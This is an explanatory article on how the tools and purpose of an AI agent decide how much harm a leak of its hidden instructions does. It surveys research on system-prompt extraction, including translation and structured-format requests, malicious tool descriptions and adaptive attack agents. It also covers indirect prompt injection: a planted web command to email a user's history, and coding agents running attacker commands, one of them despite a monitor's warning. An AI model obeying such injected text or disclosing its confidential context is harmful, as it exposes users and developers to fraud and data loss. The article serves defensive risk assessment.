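# How an AI agent's tools and purpose determine the severity of leaked instructions

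## What an AI agent's hidden instructions contain

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, connected to tools that let it act as well as write. A company that builds a product on such a model gives it written instructions on how to present itself, what it may do and what it must refuse. These instructions are normally hidden from users, but they often leak. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, point to public online collections of instructions that outsiders extracted from more than 30 commercial AI products.

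The same leaked text can do very different amounts of harm depending on the deployment, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, users and purpose. Suppose a shop's assistant has instructions stating that refunds up to $200 need no approval. If the assistant can only answer questions, publishing that line does the shop about as much harm as printing a returns policy. If the assistant can issue refunds with no further checks, a dishonest buyer can learn from the line which claims will be paid without a person reviewing them. Judging a leak's severity therefore requires facts that the leaked text may not contain.

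### Basic terms

A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. It persists across conversations, and the end user does not see it, according to *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial AI products. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives an example in which a developer's system prompt forbids copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of two famous video-game characters. The model should refuse because the developer's instruction outranks the user's.

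A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, such as a web search, a calculator or a function that sends a payment. The model learns what each tool does and how to call it from a tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and parameters. *PromptPrism* (2025), a taxonomy of prompts, divides a tool specification into the same parts. The definition of a refund tool might consist of the name "issue refund", a sentence explaining that the tool returns money to the customer's card, and two parameters, the order number and the amount.

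Hidden context is everything the application gives the model without intending the user to see it. The term spread through the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) on 3 August 2026. Where the previous edition had an entry for system prompt leakage, the new one has an entry for hidden context exposure, which according to SC Media covers system prompts, developer instructions, tool definitions and policy information. The description in SecureFlag's developer guide, *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, also includes text that the application retrieves from a knowledge base. For example, an airline's assistant might fetch the internal rebooking policy before it answers a stranded passenger. That policy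 is hidden context even though it isn't in the system prompt, and so are any notes the application has stored from earlier conversations.

All of this material and whatever the user types reach the model as one stream of text. Labels mark which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool, and models are trained to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything a tool returns. Serpa and colleagues stress that the labels are conventions. Trained models tend to follow this ranking, but nothing in their architecture keeps instructions and data apart.

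Prompt injection exploits this weakness. It is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. Serpa and colleagues give the example of a model that a developer has set to summarise a book, but that writes a cheesecake recipe in response to a user's message. The recipe is harmless, but the injection has succeeded because the model has dropped its assigned task. An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect when the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an indirect example in which a user asks whether a basketball team won last night, the model searches the web, and one of the results contains a command to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. A model that ranks its sources properly reports the score and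 ignores the command.

Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its hidden context, or reconstructing that context from the model's behaviour. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts a semantically equivalent version as a leak too, whether it took one query or several. Someone could extract a tutoring assistant's instructions by getting it to repeat them, or by asking it fifty questions, noting which ones it declines and working out the rule that explains the pattern. Extraction often works. Serpa and colleagues obtained a planted secret from 296 of the 363 models in their catalogue. An attacker can use injection to extract instructions, but a model that reveals its instructions will not necessarily obey an attacker in other matters.

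### Five kinds of content

Hidden instructions range from a few lines to tens of thousands of words. The best measurements of their contents come from *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), which used a simple program to label each paragraph of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors by its main function. The figures are rough because most of the prompts are leaks or reconstructions that nobody has verified, and the program labelled only 35 of 48 checked paragraphs correctly. For judging a leak, it is most useful to sort the contents into five kinds, based on what an outsider gains from reading them.

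Casual readers of leaked prompts tend to notice the instructions on tone and persona, which cover the assistant's name, its manner, and the length and layout of its answers. Patsakis and colleagues assigned 2.9% of the words to identity and persona and 12.4% to formatting and style. Neumann and colleagues found role and identity in more than 40% of the text segments in prompts for single-purpose assistants, against a little over 25% for general-purpose products. These instructions show outsiders how the company wants its product to come across, which can embarrass the company, sometimes deservedly. One instruction collected by Lin and colleagues reads "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." That matters to users and regulators, but it doesn't give an attacker access to anything.

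Rules of conduct set out what the model should refuse, what it should be careful about and which instruction takes priority when two conflict. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which hands parts of its work to specialised sub-agents. The sub-agent that explores a user's files was strictly forbidden to create, change or delete any. The one that runs commands was told to avoid destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. An outsider who reads rules like these learns what the model will refuse and when it will make an exception. Zheng and colleagues describe a model that gives detailed answers once a request has an educational setting, so a person who knows about this exception can present a request that way. A patient user can also work out many of the rules without a leak, by watching what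 the model declines.

Decision thresholds and filter criteria are more exact than rules of conduct, so an outsider who reads them learns precisely when the system will treat a request differently. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes a bank's chatbot whose system prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a total loan limit of $10,000. It also describes a filter that tells the model to answer any request for information about another user with a fixed refusal. OWASP says that knowing the bank's limits lets attackers exceed them, but that is true only if the chatbot alone enforces them. If the bank's payment software rejects a transfer of $5,001, knowing the limit doesn't help a customer make one. Knowing a threshold for extra scrutiny does help, because a fraudster who knows the sum at which human review starts can keep every claim just below it.

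Roles, permissions and tool definitions make up the bulk of hidden instructions. Patsakis and colleagues assigned 58% of all words to tools and the procedures for using them, and in coding agents and autonomous agents the share passed 80%. By contrast, safety policy took up about 5%. The same pattern appears in the commands that developers write most forcefully, with words such as "never" or "critical": 639 of those lines concerned tool use, and 56 concerned harmful content. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026)* 

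shows the same make-up in a working product. Its makers' system prompt sets out the agent's role, the form of the data it will receive, the limits on its actions and the required form of its output.

An outsider who reads an agent's hidden instructions can learn what the agent is able to do. SecureFlag describes a support chatbot whose instructions route customers with a certain internal tier code to a premium service. An attacker who has read the code can try to pass as a premium customer. In another SecureFlag case, the attacker obtains only the tool definitions. These contain no password and break no rule, but they give the attacker each tool's name and parameters, which can be used to aim later injections at the tools. However, Patsakis and colleagues caution that a prompt may describe a tool that was not active in the product, so leaked definitions show only what the agent might be able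 to do.

Published system prompts may omit most of this material. Patsakis and colleagues compared five system prompts that Anthropic has published with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words, with about a third on safety and 17% on tools. The leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, with 9% on safety and 57% on tools. The comparison covers only one company, but it suggests that an attacker learns much more from a leak than from the published version.

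Credentials are passwords, database logins and API keys (strings of characters that give a program access to a service). Developers sometimes put them in the hidden context so that the agent can use a tool. If they leak, an outsider gains access as well as information, and can use the credentials directly, without going through the agent again. Patsakis and colleagues ran an automated check for secrets over their 407 prompts. It flagged four files, but on inspection none held a real credential, only instructions on how to handle them. This result is reassuring about the well-known products that dominate such collections, but it is weak evidence about a small company's in-house agent, whose prompt nobody has collected.

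### The severity of a leak and the risk of an agent

Assessors rate a flaw's severity by combining how likely it is to be exploited with how much harm that would do, and express it as a band from low to critical or as a score. A key to a public weather feed may be very easy to steal, but its theft does almost no damage, so the severity is low. Theft of a customer database key would do great damage, and the severity of having one in a prompt depends on whether only three employees or anyone with a web browser can reach the agent.

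The likelihood of harm from leaked instructions depends on whether an outsider can obtain the text and whether they can then do something harmful with it. Because extraction succeeds so often, the second factor accounts for most of the difference in likelihood between deployments. SecureFlag's guide grades only impact, so an assessor must estimate likelihood separately. The guide's scale runs from informational, where the hidden context holds no secrets or security-related logic, to critical, where the context holds credentials or the application relies on secrecy to decide who may do what.

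The severity of a leak is also separate from the agent's total risk, which covers all the harm the agent could cause through its own mistakes, misuse or injection, whether or not its instructions become public. Severity depends on how much more harm an attacker can do by knowing the instructions. An agent that can transfer money and obeys almost any command hidden in an email is dangerous, but leaking its system prompt adds little if an attacker can empty the account without having read it. A leak is severe for an assistant that only answers questions about opening hours if its instructions contain a database password, even though the assistant itself can do hardly anything.

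OWASP's 2026 list ranks excessive agency third and hidden context exposure lower, as a separate entry. SC Media describes excessive agency as giving a system more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert opinion and the record of real incidents agree most clearly. The ranking helps a company decide where to spend effort across its systems, but it doesn't show how serious a particular leak is. An assessor who treats the two risks as the same will overrate leaks from powerful agents and underrate leaks from simple ones.

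### An example in three deployments

The following shop and its assistant are invented. The system prompt contains this paragraph:

> You are the assistant for a home-goods shop. Be friendly and brief. Refunds of up to $200 need no approval. Other customers' orders are private.

The paragraph contains a persona, a decision threshold and a rule of conduct, but no credentials. The shop could use it in any of three deployments.

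| Deployment | What the assistant can do | What enforces the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answer questions | Nothing needs to: the assistant has no access to orders or payments |
| B | Answer questions, look up orders, issue refunds | Only the wording of the prompt |
| C | The same as B | The payment and order systems, which check each request themselves |

In Deployment B, the assistant's compliance is the only safeguard. If a customer talks it into refunding $900 or reading out a neighbour's order, the shop's software carries out the request. Deployment C enforces the rules outside the model, in ordinary software that the model cannot override. The payment system holds any refund above $200 until an employee approves it, and the order system returns only the logged-in customer's orders. A person who extracts the paragraph reads the same four sentences in each case.

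## How easily hidden instructions can be extracted

An outsider who can talk freely with an AI agent can usually learn the gist of its hidden instructions, and sometimes the exact text. This difference affects how severe a leak is, because the gist is enough to reveal that a shop's assistant approves small refunds by itself, but an attacker who wants the $200 refund limit or a database password needs the exact text.

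### Routes to the hidden context

Most attackers start by asking the model, in conversation, to repeat, translate, summarise or reformat its hidden instructions, and if it refuses they try another way. A model that refuses a direct request will often comply with a different form of it. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) tested seven models on instructions that they kept secret when asked directly. When asked for the same instructions in a structured file format, the models leaked some or all of the text in 54% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, apparently because they treated the request as a formatting task.

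Reconstruction from behaviour needs no disclosure at all, but it gives the attacker only a paraphrase, which may contain wrong guesses.

Some agents run on the user's own computer, and their instructions come with the software. A group called Piebald AI recovered Claude Code's prompts by unpacking the published program. Two other coding assistants, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, have public source code. Outsiders can read the actual instructions by inspecting the software, and training the model to refuse to reveal them does not prevent this.

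An attacker can also publish a malicious tool and wait for people to install it. The tool's description leads the agent to call the tool and include its own context in the call, and the tool then sends that context to the attacker.

### What agreement between extractions can prove

Zheng and colleagues built JustAsk, a system in which a coding agent tries to extract other models' hidden instructions. The agent chooses among 28 prewritten strategies, half of them single messages and half longer conversations. It favours strategies that have worked but keeps returning to those it has rarely tried. With at most 20 attempts per model, JustAsk succeeded against all 41 commercial models. A single request was enough for 33 of them, and the other eight, chiefly OpenAI's GPT models, needed longer conversations.

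Zheng and colleagues did not have the true prompts of most of these models, so they defined success as agreement between extractions. They converted each extracted text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the vectors were. Identical texts score 1. The consistency score averages the similarity between attempts that used the same strategy and the similarity between attempts that used different strategies. A score of at least 0.7 counted as success. With stricter thresholds, the share of models that pass falls from 90.2% at 0.75 to 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85.

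Agreement is weaker evidence than a match with the true text, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A model trained to be helpful and honest may describe itself that way whatever its prompt contains. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, two such general descriptions score 0.891, well above the threshold. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, however the attacker asked. Zheng and colleagues also reached the models through a programming interface, where the caller normally supplies the system prompt, so some models may have had little hidden text to reveal.

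Where the true text is available, JustAsk's extracted prompts match it well, but unevenly. Its version of the prompt for one Claude Code sub-agent scored 0.94 against the text that Piebald AI had recovered, and its version of the Grok prompt, which xAI publishes, scored 0.89. The scores were 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI. In tests with known prompts, the consistency score correlated strongly with similarity to the true text, which supports using it as a rough guide to accuracy.

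JustAsk recovered actual prompt text only from Grok. It obtained detailed rules from 29% of the models and no more than a basic identity and generic guidelines from 68%. Its result of 41 out of 41 therefore means that every model discussed its instructions, not that 41 hidden prompts leaked.

### Extracting an exact secret

Nevan, a November 2026 study by Serpa and colleagues, used a stricter test. Each of 363 models had a random 16-character code in its system prompt, with an order never to reveal it in any form, including translation. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code, and only an exact copy in the reply counted as a success. Seventeen models could not take part, for example because they produce only audio. Of the other 346, 296 (86%) revealed the code.

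Most of the successful attacks were simple. Asking for a translation extracted the code from 116 models in a single message each, even though the order expressly forbade translation. Techniques prepared before the campaign accounted for 234 of the 296 successes, and the agent added 59 more while working alone for about five and a half hours.

The 50 models that did not reveal the code are mostly recent ones from large developers, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. Somewhat older models from the same companies, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, revealed it, as did Moonshot's Kimi K3. About 2,700 conversations aimed at the most resistant models produced only one more code. This is good evidence that the newest models resist extraction better, though Serpa and colleagues point out that a failed attack doesn't prove a model safe against untested techniques.

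The test also differs from a real deployment because the models had no tools and each had one meaningless string to protect. A page of rules is probably harder to guard, because a model reveals something about its rules whenever it explains a refusal. Exact matching also misses paraphrases, so a model that kept its string secret might still describe the rest of its instructions.

Hidden instructions can also be extracted from products that people have actually configured. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. The survey found 92.2% of them vulnerable to extraction, but it predates the models that did best in Nevan.

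### Long prompts and hidden output

Agents often have much longer prompts than these test targets, and their users may see only the finished result. Li, Lin and colleagues examined both differences in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (November 2026). They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, from a persona of about 100 tokens (short pieces of text) to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. When they gave these prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a standard attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also did worse when software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls, leaving only the final answer.

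Li and colleagues then built a stronger attack, ExtraHerO. It starts from a template of what an agent's prompt usually contains and fills in one part at a time. After each reply, it compares its draft of the prompt with the template and aims the next question at the gaps. It stops when the replies add almost no new words. They tried it on six agents that operate phones, web browsers or desktop computers. They placed the questions as visible text on a web page, which the agent read before typing its response.

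The reconstructed prompts were 78% to 87% similar to the true ones in overall meaning. The attack recovered between 4% and 77% of the important terms, such as the names of operations and constraints, and less than 35% for five of the six agents. Earlier attacks mostly recovered none. An attacker who uses ExtraHerO on such an agent would therefore get a fair idea of what it is for and how it works, but would miss many of the details.

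A high similarity score can also hide serious errors. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the true prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar, and a false version tells it to refuse. The two prompts score 96.7 out of 100 on a common measure of word similarity. A wrong refund limit might barely change such a score.

### Secrets in tools and malicious tools

An attacker who never talks to an agent may still be able to reach text that the agent fetches while it works. In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) gave ten agents access to email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. They hid a secret in one of these tools, told the agent to keep it confidential and planted malicious instructions in data the agent would read. Every agent leaked the secret under at least one of 14 kinds of attack.

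Evertz and colleagues also compared models that held the secret in their system prompt with models that fetched it from a single tool. With the tool, leakage rose from 14.6% to 20.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and from 22.4% to 63.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. They conclude that the tool itself increases the risk, but the comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect because the secret's location also changes. The models are now old, so the rates are of historical interest, but agents still read text that strangers can write.

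In August 2026, Jia, Wang and colleagues studied malicious tools in *ContextLeak*. The attack works only if the agent chooses the malicious tool and passes its own context to it as input. The researchers trained a model to write tool names and descriptions to make the agent do both. They rewarded the model when a simulated agent selected the tool, and rewarded it further according to how much of the context arrived intact.

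Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the model used in training, chose the malicious tool in 86% to 92% of cases. Agents running on OpenAI models not used in training chose it in 56% to 85% of cases. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it from a set of 20 tools in only 22 of 100 cases, but when it did, it passed on most of the targeted text. Four detectors that check tool descriptions for signs of an attack missed at least 97% of the malicious ones.

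The attacker here obtains the user's request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools. Jia and colleagues did not try to extract the developer's system prompt, so their results are not evidence of how easily system prompts leak. A model's resistance in conversation also does not carry over to this attack. GPT-5 mini did not reveal its code in Nevan, yet it chose the malicious tool in 65% to 81% of cases, probably because passing a user's request to a tool is a normal part of an agent's work, whereas reciting a code it was told to protect is not.

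### The effect of telling a model to keep quiet

Developers often add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to reveal the prompt. Estimates of how much this helps range from almost nothing to complete protection. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, found both extremes, depending on the model. The rows of the table use different measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

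| Test | Measure | No such instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, fixed attacks on GPT-4.1 | Prompts recovered almost exactly | 29% to 80% | 0% |
| Das and colleagues, fixed attacks on Google's Gemma 2 | Prompts recovered almost exactly | 68% to 89% | 65% to 75% |
| Li and colleagues, adaptive attack on GPT-4o | Important terms recovered | 49.9% | 14.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues, adaptive attack on four models | Similarity to the true prompt | 0.719 | 0.676 |

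By Zheng and colleagues' figures, a simple instruction reduced similarity by only 6.0%, and it made extraction slightly more successful against Claude Opus 4.5. Giving the models a full description of the known attacks and how to respond to them reduced similarity by 18.4%, to 0.587.

These results are compatible because the studies used different attackers and definitions of success. Das and colleagues used a fixed set of queries and counted only near-copies, so a model that refused those queries or paraphrased its prompt would count as safe. JustAsk changes its approach after a refusal and gets a high score for a paraphrase. Sahu and colleagues' results fall between the two. They rewrote a short confidentiality statement as explicit rules that took priority over the user's requests. Leakage through structured formats fell from 74% to 11% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 76% on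 Llama 3 8B.

A confidentiality instruction is easy to add and can stop casual attempts, but it is weak protection against someone who keeps trying. Even with a very explicit instruction, 296 of Serpa and colleagues' models revealed the code.

### What an assessor may assume

An assessor should assume that strangers who can talk freely with an agent will learn the gist of its instructions, and that they have the exact text if the agent's software runs on their computers and contains the prompt. A low success rate per attempt offers little protection, because a system prompt is usually the same for every customer and one person who extracts it can publish it. By contrast, a malicious tool that tries to extract users' own context has to succeed separately against each user.

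The same assumption applies to a credential in a prompt, even if the model kept its code in Nevan. The developer may later switch to a cheaper model, or someone may find a new extraction technique.

The assumption is too strong for some deployments. If only twelve payroll staff can reach an agent, and it reads nothing that outsiders write, the likelihood of extraction depends on those twelve people and on the company's other security. If an agent has a long, structured prompt and returns only a finished form or an action, it will probably leak its general purpose before its exact thresholds and tool names. Message limits and staff who notice repeated attempts also make extraction harder, since the strongest attacks depend on trying again after a refusal. Malicious tools are a risk only if someone can add a third party's tool to the agent.

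## How a leak of instructions leads to harm

Leaked instructions do harm only when someone uses them, either directly or indirectly. Some leaked text, such as a working password or a trade secret, can be used directly, and whoever has it needs nothing more from the agent. Other text does harm indirectly by helping someone attack the agent later, so the harm depends on whether that attack works and on what the agent can do.

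### The direct route

The simplest case is a leaked credential, such as a password. The damage depends on what the password gives access to, whether it works from any computer or only from the company's own servers, and how soon the company changes it. Once it has leaked, the agent's tools and the strength of its model no longer affect the damage.

Trade secrets are harder to value. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied products in which several agents, each with its own instructions and tools, pass work to one another. They counted the system prompts, task instructions, tools, number of agents and pattern of connections between agents as the developer's intellectual property. An attacker who knew only the product's general purpose and saw only the last agent's output recovered prompts and task instructions with an average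 success rate of 87%, and the architecture with 92% in most cases. The researchers tested the attack mainly on 810 systems they had generated for the study.

Wang and colleagues argue that a rival could use such a leak to copy, at very little cost, a system that took its developer a long time to design. Their percentages measure how much an attacker recovers, but the developer loses money only if a rival builds the copy and customers move to it. That is plausible for a specialised financial adviser but not for a shop assistant with four sentences of instructions. Any such loss is permanent, because a company can't make a leaked design useless to a rival by changing it, as it could with a password.

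According to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), someone who works out a prompt from an application's behaviour can mainly use it to imitate the application. Someone who obtains the hidden text can do the same, and may also find sensitive instructions that lead to wider security and privacy problems. The leak causes most of these wider problems indirectly.

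### The indirect route

Zheng and colleagues call prompt extraction the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack because a recovered prompt helps an attacker plan. This is plausible, but an attacker who has read a prompt must still take several steps to do damage, and each can fail.

An attacker who gets an agent to disclose its instructions can learn its rules and tools, then use that knowledge to write a better-aimed input that misleads the model into making a tool call with effects outside the conversation. In the shop's Deployment B, where the assistant can issue refunds and only the prompt's wording limits it, a dishonest buyer might get the assistant to reveal its prompt and learn that refunds of up to $200 need no approval. The buyer then claims exactly $200 for a lamp that arrived intact and persuades the model that it was broken. The model calls the refund tool, and the money reaches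 the buyer's card. In Deployment A, the buyer could persuade the model in the same way, but it could not issue the refund because it has no refund tool.

A leak helps an attacker only if the text contains useful information. Instructions about tone and layout don't help, and neither does a rule the company already publishes. Attackers can also learn useful information without a leak. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), they can inspect an agent's public tool interface while its private instructions stay hidden. In *PolicySniff* (2026), an attacker observes activity on a shared graphics processor to estimate whether an agent has to ask for confirmation before acting, without needing a reply from the service. Extracting the prompt adds less if an attacker can already infer an approval rule this way.

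An attacker who knows an agent's instructions still has to reach the agent, by talking to it, writing something it will read, or getting a user to install a tool. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the whole attack on six coding agents. They extracted the hidden instructions from copies of the agents on their own computers, so victims would see no sign of this step. They then used what they learned to tailor a malicious tool to each agent, but the attack could continue only if a victim connected that tool. Newer releases of two of the agents, Cursor and Claude Code, show the model tool names without full descriptions, which keeps much of the attacker's text from the model.

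The input must then mislead the model, which can fail even after the model has revealed its instructions. The red-teaming results depended heavily on the agent and the model. The table gives the share of attempts, up to ten for each combination, in which the agent called its command tool with the attacker's command. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

| Agent and release | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
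|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, older | 100% | – | – |
| Cursor, newer | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Cline, older | 100% | – | – |
| Cline, newer | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack always worked on the older Cursor and on Cline, which had no comparable redesign, but seldom on the newer Cursor. Xie, Luo and colleagues conclude that the redesign is the decisive defence and that the model's own resistance helps but is not enough. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. Claude Opus 4.7 never ran the command, even in Cline, so a resistant model was sometimes enough by itself, though ten attempts are too few to rule out an occasional success.

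Rules in the prompt can also help the model resist attacks. With GPT-5, the older release of Cursor ran the attacker's command in 90% of attempts, while the older releases of Cline and Trae did so in 20%. The researchers attribute the gap to rules in Cline's and Trae's prompts that restrict commands, for example by requiring the user to confirm any that come from an outside source. Cursor's prompt had no such rule. The researchers knew this only because they had extracted the prompts, so an attacker can use leaked prompts to choose which product to attack as well as how to attack it.

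A misled model does damage only if it calls a suitable tool. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an injected instruction can influence which tool the model selects, what values it passes to the tool and how it interprets the results of earlier calls, so one error can carry over into later steps. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting which tools the model can use. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built simulated applications, including a bank and an email inbox, in which agents carry out ordinary tasks while some of the data they read contains an attacker's instructions. In one defence, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any of that data. If the user wants a summary of their emails, the model picks only the tool for reading them, so it can't follow an injected command to send one. With this defence, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases.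 It can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of cases.

Some misled models also refuse part of what the attacker wants. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo's simulated bank to test whether injected instructions could make an agent email a customer's data to a stranger. The attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 93% of cases when the instructions asked for personal details other than the password. When they asked for the password alone, the attack failed every time against every model except Llama 4. These models are old, but because success can depend so heavily on what the attacker asks for, an assessor has to estimate a separate success rate for each thing an attacker might want.

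The last step is from the tool call to its effect, and ordinary software can block it. Several of the coding agents in the red-teaming study run only commands on an approved list, and others ask the user to confirm risky ones. Such a check works only if the model cannot overrule it. In one test on an older release of Claude Code, a second model inspected the attacker's command and flagged it as unsafe, but the warning was only advisory, and the main model ran the command anyway. In the shop's Deployment C, the payment system itself holds back the money, so the model cannot overrule it.

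Published attack success rates measure different points in this chain. Xie, Luo and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the agent called its command tool with the attacker's command. Debenedetti and colleagues checked the state of the simulated bank or inbox afterwards. A rate based on tool calls will overstate the harm in any deployment where software checks each call before running it.

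### The added harm of a leak

A leak is responsible only for the harm that would not have happened without it. A simple model of this added harm is:

> added harm = direct loss + the sum, over possible attacks, of (success rate when informed − success rate when uninformed) × damage

The direct loss is the harm from the direct route. An attacker is informed if they have the hidden instructions and uninformed otherwise. The success rate is the chance that every step from the input to the effect works, and the damage is the harm from one successful attack.

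Suppose dishonest customers make 1,000 refund claims of $200 each to the shop's assistant (all numbers here are invented). If the customers haven't seen the assistant's prompt, 10% of the claims succeed. If they have, 15% succeed, because they know which claims the assistant will pay on its own. The leaked paragraph contains no password or trade secret, so the direct loss is zero in every deployment.

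In Deployment B, the leak adds 1,000 × (15% − 10%) × $200, or $10,000, to the shop's losses, raising them from $20,000 to $30,000. In Deployment A, customers may persuade the assistant just as often, but it can't pay anyone. As long as the shop does not honour the assistant's promises, each success causes no damage, so the leak adds no harm.

The calculation holds the number of claims fixed, but publishing a prompt may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. An attack that nobody would have made without the leak has an uninformed success rate of zero. If 500 new claimants appear and 15% of their claims succeed, the shop loses another $15,000, which is more than it loses from the original claims succeeding more often. Informed attackers may also take more each time, for example by claiming the full $200 where they would have guessed $120. The assessor should then multiply the informed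 and uninformed success rates by their respective damage per success before subtracting.

The model's accuracy depends on its two success rates, and the uninformed rate is easier to get wrong because uninformed attackers usually know something about the agent. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, even the attacker who knows least has read public information about what the agent does. Older versions of the prompt may also be circulating. The uninformed rate should be the success rate of an attacker who has all of this information and lacks only the newly leaked text.

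### Agents that are easily misled

The formula quantifies the difference between how dangerous an agent is and how severe a leak of its instructions is. The next table again uses invented numbers, this time to compare three versions of Deployment B under the same 1,000 claims.

| Version of the assistant | Success without the leak | Success with the leak | Harm without the leak | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
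| Believes almost any claim | 90% | 92% | $180,000 | $4,000 |
| Resists most claims | 10% | 15% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Resists informed customers as well | 1% | 1% | $2,000 | $0 |

The assistant that believes almost any claim costs the shop by far the most, but leaking its instructions adds less than half as much as leaking those of the assistant that resists most claims. An attack that already succeeds 90% of the time can improve by at most ten percentage points, however much the attacker learns.

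In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), one kind of injection, placed in the data that tools returned, took control of an agent in all 144 runs. The agent ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, with no added defences. Knowing its system prompt could not have raised the attacker's success rate in that test. Keeping the prompt secret would do almost nothing to make such an agent safer, so an assessor should rate a leak from it low unless the text contains a credential or a trade secret.

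A leak also adds little harm when an agent resists even attackers who know its instructions. Every attack on Claude Opus 4.7 failed, even though the researchers had designed them using extracted instructions. A leak adds the most harm when an agent can resist only attackers who know nothing about it. Better defences against ordinary attacks can therefore increase the harm a leak adds. If the shop replaced the assistant that believes almost any claim with the one that resists most claims, its total loss after a leak would fall from $184,000 to $30,000, but the part due to the leak would rise from $4,000 to $10,000.

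### Experiments on names

The formula uses the difference between informed and uninformed success rates, which researchers have measured most often for small pieces of information. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the value of knowing two names, the user's and the model's. Their injected message posed as an urgent note from the user to the model. One version used no names, and others used the right or wrong name for the user, the model or both. The team ran each version on 629 test cases with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model.

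The message without names succeeded in 45.8% of cases (288 successes), and the message with both correct names succeeded in 47.7% (300 successes). The difference is small enough to be chance. The results for single names also look like noise, since the user's name alone raised success by 0.3 points and the model's name alone lowered it by 1.0. Wrong guesses roughly halved success, to 23.7% when the message got the model's name wrong and 23.2% when it got the user's name wrong, probably because the message then looked false.

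A sensible attacker who doesn't know the names will leave them out, so 1.9 points is the right estimate of how much knowing them helps. The penalty for a wrong name still matters if a company has changed its model since the prompt leaked, because an attacker who relies on the old name may do worse than one who never saw the prompt.

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test on their banking agent, and success rose 4.1 points, from 12.69% to 16.79%. Wrong names lowered success by only 1.59 points. The gain, about a third, is proportionally larger than AgentDojo's, but it comes from just 16 banking tasks. Both studies used models from 2024.

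Debenedetti and colleagues write that attacks benefit only marginally from side information, and these experiments are sometimes read the same way, but names are a narrow kind of side information. They make a false message look more authentic, but they don't tell an attacker which tools the agent has, which requests it refuses or when it asks for approval. *PolicySniff* also objects that the finding on names does not establish the benefit of knowing an approval policy. Measuring that benefit would require running the same injection with and without the policy information on the same deployments.

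### Experiments on hidden instructions

Few experiments compare the same attack with and without the agent's system prompt or tool definitions. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *QueryIPI*. They rebuilt five commercial coding agents from leaked system prompts and tool definitions and ran them all on Claude Sonnet 4. Their attacker offers the agent a malicious tool whose description is meant to make the agent run a harmful command whatever the user asks. A language model writes the description, tries it on the agent and revises it after each failure.

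The researchers ran this search under three conditions. In the first, the model writing the descriptions had no access to the agent's hidden instructions. In the second, it had public prompts that were related but not identical to the agent's, as if the attacker had found an outdated version online. In the third, it had the full instructions. The researchers tested the resulting descriptions on 100 combinations of command and user request for each agent.

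| Simulated agent | No hidden instructions | Similar public prompt | Full hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

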